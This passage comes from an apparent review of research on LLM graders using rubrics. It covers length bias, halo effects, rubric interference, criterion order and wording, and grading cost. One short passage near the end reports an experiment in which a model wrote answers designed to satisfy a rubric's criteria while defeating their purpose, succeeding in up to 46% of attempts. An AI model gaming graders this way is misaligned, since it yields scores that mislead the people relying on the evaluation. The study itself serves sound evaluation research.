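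Sharma and colleagues had a model try to improve their human-written criteria by rewriting them with more qualifiers and examples, but this lowered the grader's agreement with human annotators. For Gemini's research reports, agreement fell from 0.760 to 0.564 (where 1 is perfect), and the other two systems showed similar drops. Short examples in the human-written criteria had raised agreement slightly, from 0.733 to 0.760 for Gemini. If the annotators judged only the original wording, some of the drop may come from the grader correctly applying criteria whose meaning had changed.

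### When generated checklists help

A checklist of yes-or-no questions is simpler to generate than a rubric with points. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists by six methods. Some versions were shorter or longer than the basic one, one went through a round of self-criticism, and one, called "Specify", took the possible answers into account. Eight graders, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, then used the checklists to compare pairs of answers from LLMBar and to score, from 1 to 5, 250 answers from InFoBench, a test of how well models follow instructions.

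The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a grader gave inconsistent verdicts without one. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist method in the comparison task, and in none of 48 in the scoring task.

When comparing answers, six of the eight graders did worst with no checklist. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which did worst with the self-criticised checklist, and Qwen2.5-7B, which did worst with the shorter one. In the scoring task, every grader's best and worst results both came from checklist methods, so a bad checklist could be worse than none. For Gemma-2-27B, the results list the same method as both best and worst, which may be an error. No method was consistently best, although "Specify" was best for GPT-4o in both tasks.

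"Specify" can put the answer into the checklist. For a question about the derivative of 2x² + 5x, the basic checklist tests whether the response applied the right rule, while the "Specify" checklist tests whether it arrived at 4x + 5. The checklist then also serves as a reference answer, which was more useful than detailed criteria in Lin's examination experiment. But a model that solves the problem wrongly will write a checklist that fails correct answers.

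Furuhashi and colleagues also looked at individual items, using Qwen2.5-7B as the grader. In checklists that had reduced agreement with human scores, about 40% of the items contributed to the reduction, though usually only slightly. When the researchers reviewed a sample of these items by hand, they judged over 85% usable, and 77% of those overlapped with items that people had written for the same questions. Inconsistent human scoring may partly explain why usable items reduced agreement, since the three annotators' ratings of InFoBench answers correlated only modestly (0.353 on the easy set and 0.519 on the hard one).

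The gains may also have been small because the graders answered each checklist item and then gave a separate final verdict, which didn't have to follow from those answers. Soumik's rubric test had the same weakness. HealthBench instead calculates the score from the verdicts on individual criteria, so a general impression can affect the score only by changing those verdicts. Furuhashi and colleagues didn't compare these two ways of reaching a final score or test whether checklists made the graders less sensitive to length.

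## Whether the separate scores measure separate things: Arena-Hard-Auto and essay grading

In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues describe a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units", but a grader biased toward long answers might score them higher on every criterion. Splitting the score by criterion would then leave the length bias unchanged.

### When averaging reduces a length bias

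Suppose a grader's score on criterion k is

score_k = quality + b_k × length + noise_k

Here length means irrelevant length, in hundreds of words, and b_k is the number of points that each hundred words adds. (An answer's real quality differs between criteria, but a single value keeps the algebra simple.) The equal-weight average over K criteria is

average = quality + (mean of the b_k) × length + (mean of the noise_k)

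The length bias of the average is therefore the mean of the slopes b_k. If the noise terms are independent and each has variance σ², the noise in the average has variance σ²/K, so adding criteria always reduces it. Adding criteria reduces the bias only if the new criteria have smaller slopes than the old ones.

If three criteria all have slopes of 0.3, their average still has a slope of 0.3. If the slopes are 0, 0 and 0.3, the average has a slope of 0.1. The table applies both cases to two answers of equal quality, one with 200 words of padding. Each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.6.

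| Method | Slopes | Slope of final score | Noise in final score (SD) | How often the padded answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 76% |
| Three criteria, all biased | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 89% |
| Three criteria, one biased | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 66% |

Averaging three equally biased criteria favors the padded answer more often than using the single score does, because it removes much of the noise that sometimes hid the bias in the single score. The average is also more repeatable, so a developer who checked only consistency would prefer it.

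*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of essay grading, found the same limitation in repeated grading. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored Brazilian essays 189 points lower than humans did on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and averaging more runs wouldn't close that gap.

Slopes do seem to differ between criteria in some experiments. In the separate ratings that Wu and Aji collected, length mattered much less for accuracy than for helpfulness. A conciseness criterion should have a negative slope, since it penalises irrelevant length. With equal weights, slopes of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.6 average to zero, but giving conciseness half the weight of the other two criteria raises the average to 0.12.

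Averaging also dilutes real faults. If a factual error takes three points off the factuality score and doesn't change the other two scores, the average of the three falls by only one point.

The noise terms may also be correlated. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of ρ, then K scores reduce the noise only as much as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent scores would. For example, five scores whose errors correlate at 0.6 reduce the noise about as much as 1.5 independent scores would.

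A halo effect raises or lowers all of an answer's scores together, so their errors are correlated. Researchers have documented it in human raters since Thorndike's work in 1920. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has LLM graders judge one criterion at a time in its main runs. If padding creates a good impression, a halo effect can spread the bias from one criterion to the others, so that slopes of 0, 0 and 0.3 move closer to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3.

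### Five criteria on Arena-Hard-Auto

Arena-Hard-Auto is a test with 500 difficult questions that people asked in Chatbot Arena. An LLM grader compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) added five criteria to the grader's prompt: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The grader compared the answers on each criterion before giving an overall verdict. The prompt included instructions not to favour longer answers or mix criteria.

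Style scores correlated almost perfectly with overall scores across the models tested (0.999, averaged over four graders). The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and only 0.11 for conciseness. The graders apparently gave conciseness little weight in their overall verdicts, so its scores couldn't offset a preference for length in the other criteria.

Feuer and colleagues concluded that graders give some criteria far more weight than others without being told to. The correlations alone can't establish this, since a grader might form an overall impression and then base its style score on it.

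Their rewriting test provides more direct evidence. They altered one model's answers and measured how much of its score it lost. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered the score by 63%, which would turn a win rate of 40% into about 15%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%, while an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. GPT-4o-mini compressed the answers with instructions to keep every factual claim, but extreme compression can still remove explanations that a reader needs. The comparison with factual errors is more worrying, because an answer with a wrong central fact usually deserves to lose more than 13%.

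In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) used the same five criteria to examine the graders themselves. They added a step in which the grader considers how much weight each criterion deserves for the task, and had it give all five scores and the overall verdict in one reply.

Their first measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. They fit a regression:

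overall = β_0 + β_1 × correctness + … + β_5 × style + error

A more flexible version adds the squares and products of the criterion scores. Schematic adherence is the larger R² of the two versions, where 1 means that the criterion scores predict every verdict exactly and 0 means that they explain none of the variation. The table shows 1 − R² beside the share of criterion scores that the researchers' program couldn't extract from the grader's reply. The program recorded those scores as "no preference". The ranges cover different sets of models and baselines.

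| Grader | Unexplained variation | Unreadable criterion scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% | 0.6–2.7% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% | 7.9–40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–21.3% |

Unreadable scores can't account for most of the DeepSeek result. Suppose a grader's verdicts followed its criterion scores perfectly, but the program couldn't read the criterion scores for 21% of the verdicts and recorded ties instead. If the verdicts were centred on a tie, the unexplained share would be about 21%.

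Some of the unexplained variation may also come from the prompt, which tells the grader to weight the criteria for each task. A grader that follows this instruction might give correctness most of the weight for a mathematics problem and style most of the weight for a poem. In a regression with one set of weights for all 500 questions, these intended differences appear as unexplained variation. Feuer and colleagues also define a version with separate weights for groups of similar questions, but the figures in the table don't use it.

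A grader can have high schematic adherence and still grade badly. A grader that copies one overall impression into all six scores has perfect adherence, as does a program that adds up the criterion scores. Adherence can be used to detect verdicts that don't follow from the criteria, but not to establish that the criteria measure different things.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation with the simple regression and 100% with the flexible one. They argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. Averaging may explain much of the change, because each rating combines verdicts on 500 questions, so independent noise largely cancels out. The flexible regression also has 21 coefficients, while each set has only 10 to 12 models, so it would match any ratings perfectly if the researchers fitted it to one set.

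### Testing whether the criteria are distinct

Their second measure, psychometric validity, covers the difference between criteria. It is the average of three quantities:

- Cronbach's alpha measures consistency within a criterion. It is high if models that do well for style on some questions also do well for style on others.
- The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many scores. It compares a criterion's link to its own factor with its strongest link to any other. Feuer and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, with a ratio of 1.5 becoming 0.5.
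- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them. If style scores on different questions correlate at 0.50, correctness scores do the same, and style correlates with correctness at 0.48, the ratio is 0.96. The index uses 1 − HTMT, so a ratio near 1 lowers it.

Feuer and colleagues also convert the index into points on the grading scale by multiplying √(1 − index) by the scale's four-point range. Even a good index of 0.9 then implies an uncertainty of 1.3 points. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because the usual formula for the error of a test score multiplies by the standard deviation of the scores instead of the full range. The correlations themselves are safer to use.

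Those correlations were very high. In one setting, the rank correlation averaged over the four graders exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse" and conclude that the graders could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

But some of the correlation may come from real differences between the models being graded. The correlations appear to compare models' average scores, and the models in this setting ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters. OPT-125M's answers are likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's. Even a perfect grader would give them low scores on all three criteria, so the scores would correlate strongly.

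Averaging over questions strengthens such correlations. Suppose the models differ only in general ability, with a variance of 1, and each criterion score for each answer also varies independently with a variance of 4. Across individual answers, two criteria then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. After averaging over 500 questions, the independent part has a variance of 4 / 500 = 0.008, and the correlation rises to 1 / 1.008 = 0.99. A grader could therefore score the criteria quite differently on individual answers and still rank the models almost identically on every criterion.

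Feuer and colleagues also had graders judge correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The absolute scores changed a lot, but the model rankings stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that scoring all the criteria together did not cause the problems they found. The result also fits the simpler explanation that models that answer correctly more often also tend to write better.

The study's percentages may not apply to other graders, because all four graders it tested were small or old by 2025 and the share of unexplained variation differed widely between them. The study still gives good reason to check whether a grader's verdicts follow from its criteria.

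### Halo in essay grading

Essays pose the same problem. Someone who reads a lot may both argue better and make fewer grammatical errors, so scores for the two skills should correlate even if the grader judges each one perfectly. In the essay audit, the correlation between scores on the five official criteria of Brazil's national secondary-school examination ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across LLM graders and was 0.64 for human scores. These figures include the real relationship between the skills, so they don't show how much of the correlation comes from halo.

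Twelve LLM graders from four providers scored 977 essays three times each. To separate halo from real quality, the audit uses a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each score from the essay and the circumstances of the grading:

log(P_m / P_(m−1)) = essay quality − grader severity − criterion difficulty − run effect − threshold_m

P_m is the probability that the grader gives score level m, and threshold_m is the difficulty of reaching that level from the one below. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the score the model predicts. Residual halo is the average correlation between a grader's residuals on different criteria.

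Suppose the model predicts a 3 for both argument and grammar on each of four essays. One grader gives two of the essays a 4 on both and the other two a 2 on both. Its argument and grammar residuals are identical on every essay, so its residual halo is 1. Another grader gives the essays argument and grammar scores of 4 and 4, 4 and 2, 2 and 4, and 2 and 2. Its argument residuals don't help predict its grammar residuals, so its residual halo is 0.

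The audit's hypotheses and analysis, including a comparison of LLM graders with trained human raters, were registered before the full data collection. Residual halo averaged 0.264 for the LLM graders and 0.148 for the human raters. The difference of 0.116 narrowly exceeded the planned margin of 0.10, which suggested more halo in the models.

However, the models graded Brazilian essays on five criteria, while the humans graded English essays from the ASAP collection on a different set of traits. The human average also combined raters of two sets of essays, one group with a residual halo between 0 and 0.07 and the other with 0.26.

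The author therefore had 11 of the models score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the scores for each set together.

| Essays | Residual halo of 11 LLM graders | Residual halo of two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human grader on either set, and on set 7 none showed more than the less halo-prone one. This removes the apparent evidence that LLM graders show more halo than people do, but it doesn't establish that they show less. The author added the check in response to a review, after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved.

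The joint analysis may also have overstated the human raters' halo. With 11 models and two humans, the estimate of an essay's quality depends mostly on the models' scores. If a human correctly scores an essay higher than the models do on every trait, the analysis counts the shared increase as halo. This could explain why the same raters' halo was between 0 and 0.26 when human scores were analyzed alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis.

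A similar limitation applies to length bias. If every grader gives long essays extra points on every criterion, those points can raise the Rasch model's estimates of essay quality and leave no trace of the bias in the residuals. Graders could therefore show low residual halo and still share a strong preference for length. The audit did not vary essay length to test for this.

Grading each criterion in a separate call reduced the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test with 125 essays and six inexpensive graders, and halo fell for five of the six. If these figures measured only correlated errors, five scores from a joint call would be worth about 2.2 independent scores, and five from separate calls about 3.0. But separate calls can also add independent noise, which lowers correlations without making any score more accurate.

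Splitting the score can also change how severe the grading is. When 11 graders gave essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their average severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, with some graders becoming harsher and others more lenient. A developer who switches to separate criteria therefore can't assume that an old pass mark will be just as hard to reach.

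### Criteria that overlap but still add information

Experts' scores can overlap even when the rubric's designers try to keep the criteria separate. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former management consultants grade 210 reports by AI research systems. The consultants scored each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision of execution and format. A senior consultant had revised a draft of the rubric to remove overlapping judgments.

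The correlations between criteria still averaged about 0.60. The highest, 0.74, was between data integrity and precision of execution, which makes sense because a calculation based on an invented figure will usually be wrong. The lowest, 0.45, was between data integrity and format. Asthana and colleagues estimate that the five criteria measure two or three underlying qualities.

They nevertheless argue that every criterion adds information. A report passed if its average score was at least 2.5, no score was 0, and it met at least 80% of the task-specific checks. Of the 59 reports that met enough checks, 12 had exactly one score below 2. The low score was for precision of execution in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. An average can hide a single low score, so a criterion can be useful even if it correlates strongly with the others.

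The researchers go further and claim that all 12 reports would have been wrongly accepted without these three criteria. This isn't certain, because 13 of the 42 reports with no score below 2 also failed to reach the required average.

The evidence for the other two criteria, analytical rigour and relevance, is weaker. Neither was ever the only low score, and the case for them rests on their correlations with acceptance (0.47 and 0.34). But both scores are part of the average that decides acceptance, so some correlation is likely even if they add little.

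Only one expert scored each report, so some of the overlap between scores may come from that expert's general impression of the report. Asthana and colleagues plan to have two experts grade some reports independently. Comparing one expert's score for data integrity with the other's score for format would then exclude overlap caused by an impression that only one of them had.

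## Changing the rubric while the answer stays the same: interference, order, wording and cost

In the essay audit, grading each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect. Many developers would still prefer to put the whole rubric into one prompt, because that takes far fewer calls. The two methods ought to give the same verdicts, since whether an answer mentions that salt stops working in severe cold doesn't depend on whether the prompt also contains a question about readability.

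An LLM judge's verdict on one criterion often changes because of the other criteria in the same prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, calls this rubric interference. Other studies have found that the order of the criteria, the order of the score levels and the rubric's wording also affect scores. A detailed rubric may therefore keep scores steadier when someone rewrites the answer, but make them more sensitive to edits to the rubric itself.

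### Four tests for interference

A grader without interference would satisfy

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

Here c is the conversation, R and R′ are any two rubrics that include criterion r, and M(c, R)[r] is the verdict on r when grader M has all of R in its prompt. The researchers describe four ways to test this. The examples use the salt checklist.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | The grader sees a criterion alone, then with the full rubric | The question about severe cold alone, then with the other two |
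| Subsetting | The grader sees a large set of criteria, then a smaller part of it | All three questions, then only two |
| Reordering | The criteria come in a different order | Severe cold first instead of last |
| Noise injection | The prompt gains criteria from unrelated conversations | An extra question about storing insulin |

The published results seem to cover every test except subsetting. They come from three datasets: HealthBench, with yes-or-no criteria; FLASK, with three skills scored from 1 to 5; and ResearchQA, with scientific questions that each have their own criteria, scored on five levels. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset for testing (50, 174 and 100 answers respectively) and used at most ten criteria per answer.

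The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four graders. "Each" is the percentage of individual verdicts that stayed the same, and "all" is the percentage of answers whose verdicts all stayed the same.

| Change | HealthBench: each | HealthBench: all | FLASK: each | FLASK: all | ResearchQA: each | ResearchQA: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate to joint grading | 88.7 | 36 | 70.1 | 41 | 72.0 | 25 |
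| New order | 90.0 | 42 | 70.3 | 45 | 74.0 | 22 |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2 | 42 | 69.4 | 43 | 72.6 | 20 |

Separate and joint grading gave identical verdicts on a whole answer only 36% of the time on HealthBench and 41% on FLASK. When the researchers repeated an evaluation with the same rubric, every grader's verdicts matched its earlier ones at least 98% of the time.

### How much of this is interference

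The whole-answer figures are lower than the individual ones because a single changed verdict means the whole answer no longer matches. If 88.7% of verdicts stay the same and the changes are independent, all ten verdicts will stay the same for only 30% of answers. FLASK has a higher whole-answer figure than HealthBench because it has only three criteria per answer. Its individual scores were much less stable, partly because a score can move between five levels instead of two.

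The researchers also compared grading each criterion separately with grading two, four or eight together. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the whole-answer figures are almost exactly what we would expect if the changes were independent.

| Criteria in the prompt | Each verdict the same | All the same, if changes are independent | All the same, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60% |
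| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35% |

Adding one criterion changed about as many verdicts as adding seven. On ResearchQA, however, interference grew with the number of criteria. The average difference between scores from separate and joint grading rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.34 with four and 0.36 with eight.

Three quite different changes also had oddly similar effects. Each altered 10–11% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench and 30–31% on FLASK. If the content of the other criteria were the main cause, reordering the same criteria should alter fewer verdicts than adding new ones. Alternatively, about a tenth of the HealthBench verdicts may have been borderline, so that almost any change to the prompt would have flipped them.

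The 98% self-agreement doesn't rule this out. The evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. If the repeats did too, a grader would nearly always repeat even a borderline verdict. Rewording the instructions in the separate prompts would be a useful control. If that also changed 10% of the verdicts, the other criteria would have no special effect. The result is equally bad in either case for someone who needs reliable verdicts on single criteria.

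Total scores are more stable than verdicts on individual criteria, because changes can cancel out. In one FLASK example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer that filled a blank in a definition with "business ethics management". With separate calls it gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. With a joint call it gave 4, 2 and 4, so the total was 10 both times. Across the ResearchQA answers, Qwen3-32B's totals from the two methods correlated at 0.91, although only a quarter of the answers kept all their verdicts. On FLASK the correlation was 0.79.

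### Training joint grading to match separate grading

The researchers' remedy is Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains a grader to reason about each criterion in a joint prompt as it would if that criterion were alone. It needs no human labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. The grader writes a joint evaluation, with an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program cuts the evaluation into separate analyses.
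3. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. It calculates how probable each possible next token is at every point.
4. The training adjusts the grader so that its own probabilities, calculated with the full rubric in the prompt, move closer to the teacher's.

After each step, the teacher's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the grader's, so the teacher changes slowly. The training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds unrelated ones.

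SARA changes the verdicts mainly by changing the analysis that comes before them. It doesn't directly train the verdicts to match those from separate grading, because for verdicts and formatting the teacher has the full rubric in its prompt, just as the grader does. Without this part of the training, the grader could no longer write a usable report after tens of steps.

That makes sense if the grader's written analysis of one criterion interferes with its judgment of another. In a joint reply, the grader can see its full analysis of the first criterion when it assesses the second. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier parts of the text, on ten ResearchQA answers. While writing the second analysis, Qwen3-14B gave 16.8% of its attention to the first before training and 4.8% after.

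SARA often made joint grading much more consistent with separate grading. The share of answers with identical verdicts rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, and from 41% to 59% for Qwen3-32B on FLASK. The training also carried over between datasets. Qwen3-14B improved as much on FLASK when trained on ResearchQA as when trained on FLASK.

It did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the whole-answer figure stayed at 36% and individual agreement fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. It also did little for Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before giving only its scores. The whole-answer figure on ResearchQA rose from 22% to 29%, compared with 52% without thinking mode. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of splitting free-form reasoning into one piece per criterion.

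A more basic problem is that SARA treats the separate verdicts as the standard, and they may not be better. The researchers compared their graders' HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1:

| Grader | Separate | Joint | Separate, after SARA | Joint, after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
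| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 81.9% |

Before training, the two smallest graders agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they graded jointly. Training with SARA then made Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts more consistent with its separate ones and less like GPT-4.1's. With only 50 test answers, differences of a few points may be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 isn't a human expert. Still, these results don't show that separate grading is more accurate, and the researchers say that related criteria can sometimes supply useful context.

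The study didn't vary the length or style of the answers, so it can't show whether interference makes length bias worse. The best evidence is still the older experiment by Wu and Aji, in which asking GPT-4 about accuracy, helpfulness and language together more than tripled the effect of length on its accuracy ratings.

### What separate grading costs

HealthBench answers in this study have 11.5 criteria on average. Grading each criterion separately for 500 answers takes 500 × 11.5 = 5,750 calls, compared with 500 calls when all of an answer's criteria are graded together. With three graders instead of one, separate grading takes 17,250 calls.

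The bill doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of calls. This example assumes that the instructions and the conversation take up 1,000 tokens, each criterion adds 40, the grader writes 40 tokens about each criterion, and an output token costs as much as five input tokens. Many providers offer prompt caching, a discount for text they recently processed at the start of an earlier prompt. The last row assumes that cached text costs a tenth of the normal price.

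| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost, relative to joint grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1,460 | 460 | 1.0 |
| Separate | 11,960 | 460 | 3.8 |
| Separate, with prompt caching | 11,960, of which 10,500 cached | 460 | 1.3 |

Separate grading repeats the conversation in every call, but the grader doesn't have to write more, and output is the expensive part. (SARA gives back some of the saving from joint grading, since it makes graders write more. Qwen3-32B's average HealthBench evaluation grew from 466 to 762 tokens.)

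*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measures costs for current models. It compares three inexpensive LLM graders with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The 5,003 verdicts cover about 1,060 pieces of writing, so each piece has between four and five criteria on average. The table shows the cost of judging one criterion per call and, for comparison, the cost of the decision model Jev, which judges a whole rubric in one request.

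| Grader | Cost | Cost relative to Jev | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.06 | 1 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $1.80 | 29 | 859 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $4.20 | 66 | 6,298 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about $20 | 325 | 950 |

When the LLM graders judged whole rubrics instead, each cost at least 16 times as much as Jev. For Luna, separate grading therefore cost at most 1.8 times as much as joint grading, although it took nearly five times as many calls. The choice of grader affected cost far more, since Gemini cost 11 times as much as Luna for the same work.

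The choice between separate and joint grading didn't change the paper's conclusions either. With both methods, each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM graders in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. This fits the interference results, because many individual verdicts can change while the share of correct ones stays about the same. A developer who only wants to know which grader is more accurate overall can probably use either method, but the choice matters more to someone who wants to tell a student which criterion an essay failed.

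### When more graders help

If one grader's verdicts are unreliable, one remedy is to use several. *Autorubric* supports this by making a separate call for every combination of grader and criterion. In its tests on three families of models, the effects of precautions such as shuffling the options, adding examples and using several graders varied too much to justify recommending the same combination for all three.

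In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three AI research systems on 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts (kappa 0.53) and ranked the systems in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash cost a fifth to a sixth as much, but the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant only with Claude as the grader.

Extra graders are most useful when they make different mistakes, but in the comparison with decision models they mostly made the same ones. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96% of the LLM graders' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among such graders would usually confirm the mistake. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors.

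For one criterion in the *Autorubric* tests, Gemini 3 Flash had to classify the length of 100 chatbot replies. It recognised 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose. The result comes from one grader and from synthetic replies and labels, but it suggests that graders may seldom apply a rubric's penalty for verbosity.

### The order of criteria and score levels

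In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the criteria in a prompt, and the order of the descriptions for scores 1 to 5, affect six open-weight graders.

To test the order of criteria, they had the graders score short stories and news summaries on all the criteria in one reply, without explanations. A criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the grader and the dataset, and was 0.8 points at its largest. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were about half a point above their average when engagement came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth.

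To test whether the order of the score descriptions affects grades, Xu and colleagues had models grade one criterion at a time with the five descriptions in ten different orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a grader that ignored position would have picked each position 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked every position close to 20% of the time.

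They then checked whether order could change which of four answers scored highest. Averaging the scores over the ten orders produced a different winner than the usual 1-to-5 order did on 15% to 41% of prompts.

These percentages probably overstate the effect of order. The usual order gives whole-number scores, so four answers on a five-point scale will often tie. Averages over ten orders can be fractional, which breaks ties. If two answers both get a 4 with the usual order and then average 4.1 and 4.3, the winner may change only because of how the program settled the original tie. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they handled ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference for any position, but its winner still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts, which also suggests a cause other than position bias.

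For five of the six graders, position bias was weakest with three or five score levels and stronger with two or nine, so yes-or-no criteria don't avoid it. Telling the grader to ignore the order had practically no effect. Adding worked examples of the lowest and highest scores reduced the bias by about a third.

Averaging over several orders improved correlation with human scores. Across the graders, three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders worked as well as balanced ones. The improvement was clearest for graders with a strong position bias, so a developer should measure the bias before paying for three times as many calls.

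Li and colleagues found smaller effects when they changed the order of the levels or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. For GPT-4o, a random order raised the rank correlation with human scores on one dataset from 0.57 to 0.60. For the small model Qwen3-8B, a random order lowered the correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on another dataset from 0.66 to 0.51. The usual 1-to-5 order is therefore not always the best, and a stronger grader seems less sensitive to such changes.

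### Rewording and reversing a criterion

Two people would rarely word the same rubric identically. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested reusable criteria generated by six automatic methods. A model wrote five paraphrases of each criterion, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 500 pairs of answers with each paraphrase. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the results from different paraphrases.

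The averages ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, with most between 0.54 and 0.61. AgentEval, which has four broad criteria, had the highest average, and Auto-Rubric, which has twenty narrow ones, had the lowest. Narrow criteria may be more sensitive to wording, but Auto-Rubric's low average could also reflect a lack of real variation to correlate, since its criteria applied to only 3% of the prompts on the dataset where the researchers checked. AutoRule, with about 26 criteria, did about as well as methods with three to six.

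There is also no comparable correlation for repeated scoring with the original wording. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3's verdict changed at least once in five identical runs on 14% to 38% of the pairs, depending on the method. Some of the disagreement between paraphrases may come from this run-to-run variation.

Precise wording can create another weakness. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Against the original PReMISE criteria, 46% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 33% against AgentEval's broad ones. The researchers think that precise criteria gave the attacker a clear target. They then edited the criteria, for example by listing things that shouldn't earn credit or capping the score when an answer has a certain fault. The success rate fell to 36%, and agreement between graders barely changed. (A model decided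 which attempts succeeded. When people checked its decisions, they confirmed 73% of the successes.)

Reversing a criterion should often change the verdict, whereas paraphrasing it should not. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded the same answers with both versions of the criteria. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

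Many of the unchanged verdicts behind these figures could be correct. Suppose the criterion is "says that salt stops working in severe cold" and the reversed version is "says that salt works in severe cold". An answer that doesn't mention severe cold meets neither. In most of the unchanged verdicts, the grader marked both versions as not met, which happened for 82% of Gemma's answers and 65% of Llama's. It marked both as met, which would usually be a contradiction, for only 0.8% and 3.1%. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but they don't say for how many pairs an answer could fail both versions.

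In their other test, they kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The grader gave the right verdict on both answers in 37.7% of 493 pairs and the wrong verdict on both in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25% for both figures, so the grader was only somewhat better than chance. Despite a manual check, some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The result shouldn't be assumed to hold for current frontier models, but it is still relevant because small open models are cheap and therefore popular as graders.

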